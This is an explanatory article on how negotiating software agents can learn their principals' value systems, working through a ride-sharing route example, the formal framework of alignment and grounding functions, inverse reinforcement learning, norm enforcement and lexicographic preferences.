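# Learning the value systems of people represented by negotiating software agents

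## Software agents that make agreements for people

Value system learning is the problem of inferring, from examples and observed behaviour, what values such as fairness, privacy or sustainability mean in a particular setting and how much each matters to a particular person. The problem arises whenever a software agent, a program that acts with some independence, makes agreements for someone, called its principal. The agent may be a short hand-written bargaining routine or a language model, but without some account of what its principal cares about, it will reach a good agreement only by luck.

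Two people sharing a car between towns, Marta and Piet, might leave the choice of route to their software agents. The city-centre route is short, but congestion makes the car burn a lot of fuel. The highway takes slightly longer and uses much less fuel. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduced these two routes as an example. It scores them on efficiency (travel time) and sustainability (fuel use), both as negative numbers, so a score closer to zero is better. The paper's example has only one traveller, who gives efficiency twice as much weight as sustainability, as Marta does. Piet gives efficiency four times as much weight, so adding him means the agents have to negotiate.

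| | City centre | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Sustainability | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Marta's total (2 to 1) | −5.6 | −5.4 |
| Piet's total (4 to 1) | −9.2 | −9.6 |

Marta cares more about time than fuel, but she would take the highway because it saves a lot of fuel and adds only a small delay. Piet would drive through the city, so their agents have something to negotiate. Piet might accept the highway if Marta pays for the fuel or if they leave when it suits him. The preferred route changes from the highway to the city when time matters about 2.7 times as much as fuel. If Marta's agent estimated that she values time over fuel by 3 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, it would correctly rank time above fuel but argue for the city route, even though she would prefer the highway.

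### Agreement Technologies

Since the mid-2000s, researchers have studied such agents under the name Agreement Technologies. In the field's handbook, *Agreement Technologies*, Ossowski defines these technologies as systems of autonomous programs that bargain with one another, usually for people, until they find terms that all sides can accept. Michael Wooldridge introduced the term in conversations at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, in 2004, and Nicholas Jennings used it as the title of a keynote in 2005. In 2007, as part of a Spanish national project, Carles Sierra named five areas as the field's building blocks. The research network COST Action IC0801 ran from 2008 to 2012, with about 200 researchers from 25 European countries and a working group for each of Sierra's areas.

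Much of the early concern was with software engineering, because programs by different designers had to work together without being able to inspect each other's code. Sierra, Botti and Ossowski, in *Agreement Computing*, proposed dividing every such interaction into two phases, in which the programs first generate an agreement and then execute it. A run-time check would establish whether the interaction satisfies the agreement, much as type-checking does for the values in a procedure call. Signing an agreement guarantees little by itself, though, since an agent may choose whether to fulfil it, according to COST, the European programme behind the network. COST adds that the agent should fulfil the agreement when its standing agreements oblige it to.

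Researchers usually draw the five areas as a tower of layers. Semantics comes first, because agents from different designers may use the same word for different things. They have to align their ontologies, the formal vocabularies in which they describe the world. If "cost" includes tolls for Marta's agent but only fuel for Piet's, the two agents could accept the same price while meaning different sums. Norms, the rules that permit, require or forbid actions, then determine which agreements are valid. A ban on older diesel cars in the centre, for example, would rule out the city route for some drivers before bargaining began. The organisational layer structures how the agents reach an agreement, for instance by giving drivers and passengers on a ride-sharing platform different roles and setting who makes the first offer.

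Within those limits, the agents negotiate by exchanging offers or argue by giving reasons for them. Sierra and colleagues regard negotiation as the only way to agree on terms, because the agents are autonomous and cannot see how the others work. The trust layer records who honoured past agreements, which helps an agent decide whether to sign with the same partner again.

All of this machinery surrounds the bargaining. Marta's 2 to 1 appears in none of the layers; her agent has to bring it along.

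### Agreements that break no rule

If Marta's agent does represent her values with a ratio of 3 to 1, both agents propose the city route and agree in one round. Marta then travels by the road she likes less, even though the agents share a vocabulary, the route is legal, the agents followed the platform's procedure, and both sides improve their reputations by keeping the agreement.

Norms could not have prevented this, because they belong to the system as a whole and apply to all its agents, while each agent has its own values. Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*. They would like agents to choose their norms together with their values in mind, but they concede that the resulting norms may still conflict with some individuals' values. Stricter norms would not help either, because a cap on fuel that suited Marta would also bind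 Piet.

Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, similarly distinguish values, which motivate people from within, from norms, which motivate them from outside and express what they expect of one another. They treat a principal and an agent as a duo in which the agent provides the convenience of automation and the principal is accountable for what both of them do. If Marta's agent acts against her values and makes a deal she would have refused, she is still accountable for it. They also point out that an agent can comply with a norm while acting against its principal's values, or act in line with those values while breaking the norm.

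Some of these conflicts cannot be resolved by any learning algorithm. One of their examples is mandatory vaccination for a person whose values oppose it. Even a perfect estimate of that person's values would only reveal the conflict. To remove it, either the organisation has to revise the norm or the person has to reconsider. Better learning could have resolved Marta's case, because the norms allowed two routes and, with a better estimate of her weights, the agent would have picked the other one.

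Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) warn in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that asking people directly about their value preferences often produces incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what they do in real life. They prefer to observe people's actions and the justifications people give for them. Inferring values from actions requires a few concepts from economics and machine learning.

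### From behaviour to preferences

A preference order ranks options from worse to better, with ties allowed. A utility function represents such an order by assigning higher numbers to higher-ranked options. Marta's totals of −5.6 and −5.4 are one utility function for her order over the two routes. Another is −56 and −54, which represents the same order equally well.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for a sequence of choices, such as which road to take at each junction of a car journey. It has states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of reaching each state after each action), and a reward for every step. In the road example of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, the states are road segments, an action is the choice of the next segment, and transitions are certain. Transitions can be uncertain in other settings, and this is one place where norms can enter the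 model, because an action that violates a norm may lead to different states depending on whether somebody detects and punishes the violation. When several values matter, the model has one reward per value and becomes a multi-objective MDP.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions that occur. A trajectory's score is the sum of the rewards along it. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest possible expected score.

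Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's trajectories and looks for the reward function they appear to maximise, assuming their behaviour is optimal or close to it. If Marta takes the highway fifty times, she must give some weight to fuel, but her trips don't determine how much, because every ratio below about 2.7 to 1 fits all fifty equally well.

Comparisons can supply more detail than trips. Instead of watching what Marta chooses, one shows a judge two options and asks which is better on some value, and by how much. The Bradley–Terry model connects such answers to scores. If option *a* has score *s*(*a*) and option *b* has score *s*(*b*), the preference for *a* over *b* is

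exp *s*(*a*) / (exp *s*(*a*) + exp *s*(*b*)).

The highway scores −1.2 on sustainability and the city route scores −2.0. The exponentials of these scores are 0.301 and 0.135, and dividing 0.301 by their sum gives 0.69. Equal scores would give 0.5. The result depends only on the difference of 0.8 between the scores, so adding ten to both would not change it. The 0.69 is usually read as the probability that a somewhat erratic judge would call the highway more sustainable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues read it as a fixed degree of preference, with no randomness. A learning algorithm applies the formula in reverse, starting from 0.69 and calculating the difference of 0.8 as the logarithm of 0.69/0.31.

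### The value learning problem and its relatives

The wider question of how a machine could learn what to value is older than this application. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) asks how one could build a superintelligent system that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intend. It argues against writing the goals by hand because a simple goal leaves out most of what people care about, and a powerful optimiser will push whatever the goal omits to extremes. For example, if a system is told to bring about as many signs of positive human emotion as it can, the best solution is a vast number of cheap animatronic figures that mimic happiness. Forbidding that solution leaves the system maximising the same wrong thing in another way.

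Soares's alternative is that a program could perhaps learn to rate outcomes from labelled examples, just as programs learn to spot cats in videos even though hardly anyone could write a formal rule for doing so. Most of the difficulties Soares lists concern data. A training set may never vary some dimension that people care about, in which case the system ought to notice the gap and ask about it. Labels can also stop matching anything in the system's model of the world. If programmers teach a system to value diamond by counting carbon atoms, and the system later adopts a model of physics built from protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find anything to count.

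A route-planning agent faces a mild form of the first difficulty, because scores for time and fuel contain no information about how dangerous a road is. The second difficulty hardly affects it, since its states and actions stay fixed. In this sense, value system learning is a small, restricted part of Soares's problem, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues know of no proposal that addresses the whole problem.

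In related work, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The human therefore has a reason to teach the robot. The paper objects to having a robot watch a human and adopt the human's reward as its own, because a robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should not end up wanting coffee for itself.

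In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. If θ is 0.49, a human acting as if alone makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth only 1.00. If the robot started with every θ equally likely and assumes the human is acting as if alone, it infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot interprets this as a sign of near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that demonstrating as if alone is in general not the best way to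 teach, and they tell designers to expect users to depart from it. A principal who knows that a negotiating agent is learning can therefore help it learn, but an algorithm that assumes routine behaviour will misinterpret the help.

Learning from human feedback does not require demonstrations. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) first learn a reward function from a user's feedback, then train an agent by reinforcement learning to maximise it.

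Both approaches produce a reward function, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues observe that rewards learned from feedback generally have no explicit link to particular human values. The mathematics allows such a link. In the office-supplies game, for example, θ is a weight between two named goods. But the game's designers supplied those names, and it is easier to agree on what counts as a paperclip than on what counts as fair.

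A single unlabelled score over routes could reproduce Marta's past choices perfectly, but her agent needs named values to explain why it conceded something. If it scores time and fuel separately, it can report how many extra minutes it accepted to save a given amount of fuel, and she can object to that rate of exchange. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) makes such explanation part of its definition of value-aware AI, which has to understand a person's value system, abide by it, and explain its own behaviour and that of others in terms of it. Osman also remarks that AI research has usually specified values by labels alone, with no formal account of what they mean. Supplying that account requires extra data, since somebody has to compare options on each value separately. What the agent learns may also not apply in other situations. In an example from Liscio and colleagues, a person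 who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the two during a pandemic.

Liscio and colleagues also divide value inference into three steps. Identification finds the values relevant to a context, estimation works out how each person prioritises them, and aggregation combines the individual value systems into one for the group. Value system learning, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define it, takes the list of values as given, leaves out aggregation and focuses on estimation. It also adds a task that is not a separate step in that scheme, which is learning what each value means before estimating anyone's priorities.

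Liscio and colleagues argue that people's values are often implicit in their own thinking, so behavioural data may not show them. They also cite the criticism that inverse reinforcement learning cannot feasibly estimate a person's preferences and degree of rationality at the same time. They want agents that help people reflect on their values. In their example, a woman called Amber takes part in an online consultation on pandemic rules, and the value system estimated for her differs noticeably from the group's. The list of values may lack one that she holds, the agent may have misinterpreted her behaviour, or the system may have combined everyone's views incorrectly, so her agent asks her why she upvoted a particular proposal.

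## The problem stated formally

Marta's agent needs a way to score roads on efficiency and sustainability, and a rule for how those scores combine into her ranking of the roads. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat the two as separate mathematical objects. Their definitions start with a bare label and end with a test for whether two descriptions of a person's values are equivalent.

### From a label to a ranking

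The framework starts from a set of values *V* = {*v*₁, …, *v*ₘ}, each of which is only a label. The idea comes from Osman and d'Inverno's *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024), which describes values as abstract concepts that guide behaviour and whose meaning changes with context and over time. A program can use a label such as "sustainability" only after someone links it to something the program can compute.

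An alignment function provides that tie. For a value *v*ᵢ, the function *A*ᵢ assigns a real number to every entity *e* in a set *E*. An entity *e′* is at least as aligned with the value as *e* exactly when *A*ᵢ(*e*) ≤ *A*ᵢ(*e′*). In the road example, *E* contains the city route *e*₁ and the highway *e*₂.

The grounding function *G* lists all the alignment functions, so that *G*(*e*) = (*A*₁(*e*), …, *A*ₘ(*e*)). Here *G*(*e*₁) = (−1.8, −2.0) and *G*(*e*₂) = (−2.1, −1.2). These pairs describe only the roads, not Marta or Piet.

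An agent's value system is a weak order over *E*, a preference order in which any two entities can be compared and preferences are never circular. In this framework, "value system" refers to the ranking itself, whereas in everyday speech it would refer to the set of priorities behind the ranking.

The value system function represents the agent's priorities by combining the scores into one number with an aggregation function *f*. The function must satisfy *f*(*G*(*e*)) ≤ *f*(*G*(*e′*)) exactly when the agent ranks *e′* at least as high as *e*. For Marta, *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *y*, which gives totals of −5.6 for *e*₁ and −5.4 for *e*₂. Marta therefore prefers the highway, although a rule based only on efficiency, her most important value, would have chosen the city.

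Since *f* depends only on the scores, two roads with identical scores always tie. If a coastal road took the same time and fuel as the highway, no choice of *f* could represent Marta preferring it for the view.

The weights also depend on the units, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out. If the efficiency scores are in hours, converting them to minutes gives −108 and −126. With the same weights of 2 and 1, the totals become −218 and −253.2, so the city route wins. Dividing Marta's efficiency weight by 60, from 2 to 1/30, restores her ranking. We therefore need to know how the grounding measures efficiency to interpret a claim like "efficiency counts double".

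In an earlier version of the framework, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) started from rankings instead of scores. They defined alignment with a value as a weak order, and an alignment function as one way of putting numbers to that order. They assumed that people have some inherent alignment function, even if nobody knows it or can easily elicit it. The assumption matters because a weighted sum depends on how far apart the scores are, and a ranking gives only their order. For example, changing the highway's sustainability score from −1.2 to −1.9 leaves it ahead of the city's −2.0, so the ranking on sustainability is unchanged, but Marta's total for the highway drops to −6.1 and she switches roads.

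### When two descriptions are equivalent

Two value system functions are equivalent over *E* if they rank the entities in *E* the same way, even if they use different weights or groundings. Marta's function in hours with weights 2 and 1 is equivalent to the one in minutes with weights 1/30 and 1. It is also equivalent to the version in hours with weights 2/3 and 1/3, which sum to 1. The framework can therefore restrict itself to weights that sum to 1 without losing any value system that a weighted sum could express.

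Whether two functions are equivalent depends on the options being compared. With equal weights of 1 and 1, the city route scores −3.8 and the highway −3.3, so the highway still wins and the function is equivalent to Marta's. Suppose there is also a country road *e*₃ that is slow but economical, with scores of (−2.5, −0.9). Under Marta's weights, it scores −5.9 and ranks last, behind the city route. Under equal weights, it scores −3.4 and ranks ahead of the city route, so the two functions are no longer equivalent.

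### Two tasks

The learning problem consists of two tasks, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call value grounding learning and value system identification. The first is to infer an alignment function for each value from comparisons of entities on that value alone. The second is to infer, from a grounding and a particular agent's choices, the aggregation function *f* that explains those choices. An equivalent function is good enough, so an algorithm that returned equal weights for Marta after seeing only the first two roads would have solved the task as stated.

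The two tasks use different data, so either can be done without the other. A judge who says that the highway is more sustainable than the city route reveals nothing about how much sustainability matters to anyone. Identification needs a grounding, but researchers could obtain it without a learning algorithm, from a questionnaire or from measurements of fuel use and travel time. A single grounding can then serve every principal on a platform, and only the weights have to be inferred for each person.

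Errors in the grounding carry over to the identification of the value system. If the grounding wrongly scored the highway at −1.6 on sustainability, the gap in fuel would shrink from 0.8 to 0.4. Marta's choice of the highway would then imply that she values efficiency at most 1.33 times as much as sustainability. This would exclude her true ratio of 2, even though the identification algorithm had made no mistake.

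### What the problem takes for granted

To make the problem solvable, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add three premises to the definitions: the relevant value labels are known, everyone understands them in much the same way, and the available data include both expert comparisons on each value and rational choices that express each agent's value system.

Whether the labels are known depends on who draws up the list. Osman and d'Inverno report that when they worked with doctors and firefighters, the institutions specified the relevant values in advance. With uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks within one's social network, fairness emerged as an important value only in design meetings with potential users.

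A missing label can distort the weights of the others. Suppose the highway has cameras that record number plates, and a driver who otherwise shares Marta's weights avoids it because she dislikes being tracked. If privacy is not on the list, an algorithm limited to efficiency and sustainability can explain her choice only by concluding that time matters to her more than about 2.7 times as much as fuel. In a later negotiation over departure times, her agent might make concessions to save minutes that she hardly cares about.

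The uHelp project also provides a real counterexample to the shared grounding. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to keep out people who asked for help and never offered any. This definition didn't suit a community that supported older people, who mostly asked for help and did not volunteer. Its members took fairness to mean an even division of work among the volunteers. If a man of eighty asks for help with ten errands and offers none, and ten volunteers do one errand each, the arrangement is about as unfair as possible by the first definition and perfectly fair by the second.

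Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite these two meanings of fairness and concede that a shared grounding need not exist. They argue that in some settings, such as medicine, people largely agree on what the values mean, and that a common grounding makes value systems comparable. Without one, a weight of 0.7 on fairness in each community would measure concern for different things. But comparability is only a reason to want a common grounding, not evidence that one exists. The companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), requires somewhat less, namely a near-consensus that is sufficiently coherent with people's individual groundings.

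One could also split the label. Osman and d'Inverno arrange values in a taxonomy, where "balanced give and take" and "balanced workload" are more specific concepts under "fairness". If each became a separate value, both communities could accept the same grounding and differ only in their weights. But someone would have to notice the ambiguity before the learning began, so this solution relies even more on the assumption that the labels are known.

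The premise about choices fails whenever someone has an errand. If Marta has to collect a prescription in the centre, she drives through the city, which looks like evidence that she cares a lot about time. If she takes the highway on other days, no single ratio makes both choices strictly best.

Another objection is that people rarely calculate when they judge what is right. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that fast intuitions and feelings drive most moral judgements. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that their model may not match how people reason. They hypothesise that it can still represent the outcomes of that reasoning precisely enough for an artificial agent, and they plan to test this in real-world settings. This answers the objection about intuitions, because a driver who chooses by feel may still choose as if she had added up scores. It does not resolve the prescription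 example, where the outcome has nothing to do with the listed values.

### From whole routes to single steps

So far each route has been one indivisible option, but a driver makes a series of choices, which an observer sees as a trajectory (*s*₀, *a*₀), (*s*₁, *a*₁), and so on. To extend the definitions to trajectories, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat them as the entities and define a Markov Value Decision Process. This is a multi-objective MDP (*S*, *A*, *T*, *V*, **R**), where *S*, *A* and *T* are the usual states, actions and transition function, *V* is the set of value labels, and **R** = (*R*₁, …, *R*ₘ) contains one reward function for each label.

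Three assumptions connect this process to the earlier definitions:

- A1: the alignment of a trajectory with a value is the sum of that value's rewards along the trajectory.
- A2: a weighted sum of the alignments, with no negative weights, represents the agent's value system.
- A3: rational agents that choose by their values, and by anything else only to break ties, can reproduce people's value-based decisions.

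Under A1, the reward vector **R** determines the grounding of every trajectory, and a reward *R*ᵢ is an alignment function for one-step trajectories. The companion paper also allows a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards when short-term alignment matters more.

A2 allows a person to be indifferent to a value, giving it a weight of zero, but not to oppose it. Other models allow opposition. Osman and d'Inverno let importance range from −1 to 1 in their example, and note that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scale has a score for values a person opposes. Weighted sums also have other limits, such as being unable to express some strict priorities.

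### How a value system becomes one reward

A1 and A2 together turn a value system into an ordinary reward function. Take an agent with weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₘ and a trajectory τ. By definition, the agent's value system function is

*f*(*A*₁(τ), …, *A*ₘ(τ)).

A2 makes this a weighted sum over the values:

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *A*ᵢ(τ).

A1 replaces each alignment by a sum over the steps *t* of the trajectory:

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σₜ *R*ᵢ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

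The order of addition doesn't matter, so the sum over steps can go on the outside:

Σₜ [ Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *R*ᵢ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ].

The expression in brackets depends only on the current state and action and gives a single number per step, so it is an ordinary reward function. For Marta it is *R*(*s*, *a*) = 2*R*₁(*s*, *a*) + *R*₂(*s*, *a*), and for Piet it is *R*(*s*, *a*) = 4*R*₁(*s*, *a*) + *R*₂(*s*, *a*). The roads and the grounding are the same for both.

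To see this in numbers, divide each route into two segments whose scores add up to the totals above.

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Marta's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| City: approach road | −1.0 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| City: centre | −0.8 | −1.6 | −3.2 |
| **City: whole route** | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway: access road | −1.3 | −0.8 | −3.4 |
| Highway: main stretch | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| **Highway: whole route** | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

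Adding Marta's rewards segment by segment gives the same totals as weighting the whole routes. On the first segment alone, the city route scores better (−2.4 against −3.4), so her agent has to plan ahead to find the better route. With discounting, the city route would have the higher total if the second segment's reward counted for less than about 0.83 of its full amount.

When transitions are uncertain, the agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards up to some horizon. Linear weights still work here because, as *AETDICE* (2026) notes, a weighted sum commutes with the expectation, so averaging the scores and then weighting them gives the same result as weighting them first. The problem is then a standard MDP with one reward, and standard methods of reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning apply to it. This is the practical benefit of A1 and A2. The weights are explicit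 in the reward, so an algorithm that recovers the reward by estimating them can report how the values trade off.

However, the definition of equivalence has a gap under uncertainty, because it compares trajectories but not gambles between them. In the three-road example, suppose the highway closes without notice half the time, diverting drivers onto the country road. With weights 2 and 1, the gamble scores −5.65 on average and the city route −5.6, so Marta should take the city route. With weights 1.6 and 1, the three roads rank the same, so the two functions are equivalent by definition. But the gamble now scores −4.73 and the city route −4.88, so the second function recommends the highway instead.

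### Where the reduction fails

The derivation fails if a person combines values in some other way. Suppose a driver judges a trip by its worst-served value, meaning the lower of its two scores. The city route's lower score is −2.0, for fuel, and the highway's is −2.1, for time, so this driver prefers the city. The obvious way to build a one-step reward is to take the lower score on each segment. The total is then −2.6 for the city (−1.0 and −1.6) and −2.1 for the highway (−1.3 and −0.8), which reverses the preference. This happens because time is worse served on one city segment and fuel on the other, so adding the lower scores gives a total below the city's score for either value.

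A better-designed reward would not solve the problem in general. Suppose a trip has two legs, each with a fast option worth one point of efficiency and a green option worth one point of sustainability. Taking one of each gives totals of (1, 1), so the worst-served value gets 1. Taking the same option twice gives (2, 0) or (0, 2), so the worst-served value gets 0. The reward on the second leg would therefore have to be higher for green after a fast first leg, and higher for fast after a green one. No reward function can meet both requirements, because the reward depends only on the current state and action, which don't record the choice made on the first leg.

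Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove more generally that if a single reward ranks all policies the same way as a rule over several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards also gives that ranking. The worst-served rule therefore cannot be reduced to one reward unless one value scores no higher than any other under every policy, and so determines the ranking by itself. In the road example, fuel is the worst-served value on one route and time on the other, so this exception does not apply.

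Their proof requires the reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable one would exist for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The stricter requirement is appropriate for value systems because a negotiating agent often cannot get its principal's favourite option and then needs her ranking of the others.

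Non-linear rules also leave open when to apply the rule, a question that does not arise with weights. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes applying it to the totals of each finished trajectory and then averaging from applying it at every step and adding up the results. One can also average the totals first and apply the rule to the averages, as Skalse and Abate do. Suppose a road scores (−4, 0) on half of all mornings and (0, −4) on the other half. The averages are (−2, −2), so the worst-served value gets −2, but on each morning the worst-served value gets −4. A road that always scores (−3, −3) is therefore worse if the totals are averaged first, but better if the rule is applied to each trip first. The framework defines a value system as a ranking of trajectories, so applying the rule to each finished trip fits it more closely.

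A1 can fail in the same way, even for a single value. In *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023), Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues observe that the fairness of a decision often depends on earlier decisions. When Marta and Piet share the driving on Monday and Tuesday, it is fair for Marta to drive on Tuesday only if Piet drove on Monday. The argument about the two legs, with "Marta drives" and "Piet drives" in place of "fast" and "green", shows that no reward for Tuesday alone can measure fairness. Alamdari and colleagues add that fairness often needs checking during a process as well as at its end. If Marta drove for fifty days and Piet for the next fifty, the final tally would be even, but Marta would have had grounds to complain for most of that time.

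Putting the relevant history into the state fixes both failures. If Tuesday's state records who drove on Monday, an ordinary reward can depend on that. However, this makes the set of states larger, and the history may keep growing. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes a memory in which older events gradually fade, so that its size stays bounded however long the process runs. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) states another drawback in its title. For example, a driver who balances time against fuel over a whole trip has to keep measuring both on the way.

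### How norms enter

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues capture the effects of norms only through the chance of detection and punishment in the transition function *T*. None of the five components of the process contains the norms themselves.

The idea builds on earlier work in which norms were explicit. In *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi describe a norm by its type (obligation or prohibition), the states in which it applies, the states it obliges or prohibits, and a sanction, which consists of a penalty and a forced move to another state. A separate function gives the probability of detection. In their simulation, agents travel along lanes with a prescribed direction, and an agent caught going the wrong way is penalised and has to turn round.

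In the road example, suppose the city bans older diesel cars such as Piet's from the centre. With probability *p*, a patrol stops him and sends him on a detour that adds 0.8 in time and 0.4 in fuel. The transition function now has two outcomes for entering the centre, the detour with probability *p* and a normal passage with probability 1 − *p*. With Piet's weights of 4 and 1, the detour lowers his total by 3.6, so his expected total for the city route is −9.2 − 3.6*p*. His total for the highway is −9.6. He should risk the centre if *p* is below about 0.11 and take the highway otherwise.

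Piet therefore takes the highway if *p* is 0.2, although his values have not changed. An algorithm that does not model the ban would wrongly infer from this choice that his ratio of time to fuel is below 2.7. If the transition function includes the ban, the algorithm can infer only that the ratio is below about 6.3, which is less precise but consistent with Piet's actual ratio of 4.

This works because a detour uses time and fuel, which the grounding measures. A fine would not be represented unless money was one of the listed values, because the process has only value rewards and no separate term for penalties. *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2016) models norm-compliant agents separately from self-interested ones. A Markov Value Decision Process can represent a driver who obeys the ban because it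 is a rule, even with no patrols, only if a value such as lawfulness is on the list.

The transition function must also reflect what the driver believes about enforcement. In *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information* (2014), Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes trained simulated agents under different probabilities of detection for illegal parking, then put them all in a world where the probability was 0.5. Agents trained to expect less enforcement received more sanctions than they expected, so they could tell that something was wrong. Agents trained to expect more enforcement avoided the forbidden spot, got the reward they expected, and had no reason to change.

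Piet could be in the same position. If he believes that the patrol stops one car in five when it really stops one in twenty, he will keep to the highway and never find out. An algorithm that assumes he knows the true figure would conclude that his ratio is below about 3.2, which rules out his actual ratio of 4.

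## Orderings, weights and values that cannot be compared

Marta's value system is a weighted sum only because assumption A2 requires it. The general definition allows any complete ranking without cycles, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that A2 limits the value systems an agent can hold. A person might put one value strictly above another, or weigh the two differently on different days. They might also decline to rank two options, which even the general definition rules out.

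### Strict priority

A lexicographic order ranks options by the most important value and uses the next value only to break ties, as a dictionary does with the letters of words. A driver who puts efficiency first takes the city route because its efficiency score is −1.8 and the highway's is −2.1, however much fuel the highway would save.

Over a finite set of options, a weighted sum can reproduce such a driver's choices. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, prove that this works exactly when each value's weight, multiplied by the smallest gap between two of its scores, exceeds the sum of the lower values' weights, each multiplied by that value's largest gap. The two roads differ by 0.3 in efficiency and 0.8 in sustainability, so the weight on efficiency must be more than about 2.7 times the weight on sustainability.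 Piet's ratio is 4 to 1, so nobody could tell from these two roads alone whether he trades time for fuel at all.

Piet and the strict driver would choose differently if offered a ring road that scores −1.9 on efficiency and −1.2 on sustainability. Piet would accept the small delay, because his total for the ring road is −8.8, compared with −9.2 for the city. The strict driver would stay in the city. Imitating her with weights now requires a ratio of efficiency to sustainability above 8, and the required ratio grows without limit as the difference in time shrinks.

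If travel time can take any value in a range, no ratio is large enough, and no other real-valued formula works either. Kohli and Jedidi trace this result back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954. The usual proof assumes that some function *u* ranks all possible roads as the strict driver does. For each travel time, *u* must give a road that burns little fuel a higher number than one that burns a lot, which leaves an interval between the two numbers. Intervals for different travel times cannot overlap, because every faster road outranks every slower one. Each interval contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as travel times. But the real numbers in any range outnumber the fractions, so *u* cannot exist. The strict driver therefore has a value system in the framework's sense, but no value system function.

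Even though a program stores scores to a limited number of digits, this problem matters in practice when outcomes are uncertain, because probabilities vary continuously even when there are only three roads. The standard theory of choice under risk has a continuity axiom, under which, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Strict priority violates this axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. If a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms except continuity, expected utility still represents them, but each utility is a list of numbers compared lexicographically. The paper extends this result to sequences of events. The rewards become lists too and still accumulate step by step, so an agent can plan with strict priorities, though not with a single number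 as the reward at each step.

Strict priority has a serious drawback, though. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. If Marta ranked accidents this way, her agent would accept a detour of any length to cut the risk by one in a billion. Since two roads almost never carry exactly the same risk, the agent would almost never consider time or fuel.

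### Learning an order from choices

*On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* (Schmitt and Martignon, 2006) studies comparisons between options with yes-or-no attributes, such as guessing which of two German cities is larger from whether each is a state capital or has a football team in the national league. If the examples contain errors, finding the order of attributes that makes the fewest mistakes is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm is likely to exist. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee getting within a constant factor of the fewest mistakes. If some order fits every example, a greedy algorithm finds it by repeatedly choosing the attribute that does best on the pairs still undecided. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

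This hardness should matter little for a negotiating agent, because five values have only 120 possible orders and a program can try them all. For longer lists, Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, offer a genetic algorithm that predicts new preferences better than a greedy algorithm does. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022) deals with a harder case, in which the learner sees what people chose but not what they turned down.

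One study suggests that some people do have such orders. Kohli and Jedidi had 69 business students rate 16 laptops that differed in price, memory, brand, processor and hard drive. A weighted sum best described 23 of the students, and some kind of lexicographic rule described the other 46. Only 14 of those 46 followed the plain version. Another 28 treated some levels of an attribute as equal, as one student did with Dell and Compaq. The count for lexicographic rules is probably too high, because the procedure assigned a weighted sum only if it fitted significantly better, and 16 laptops give a weak test. The result also may not apply to values such as fairness or privacy, which are very different from laptop features.

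Kohli and Jedidi simulated people who rank attributes strictly, with some errors in their answers, and found that a standard method for fitting weights usually gave zero weight to every attribute but one. An agent that learned this way would treat fuel as worthless to a driver who uses it to break ties, and might concede it without getting anything in return.

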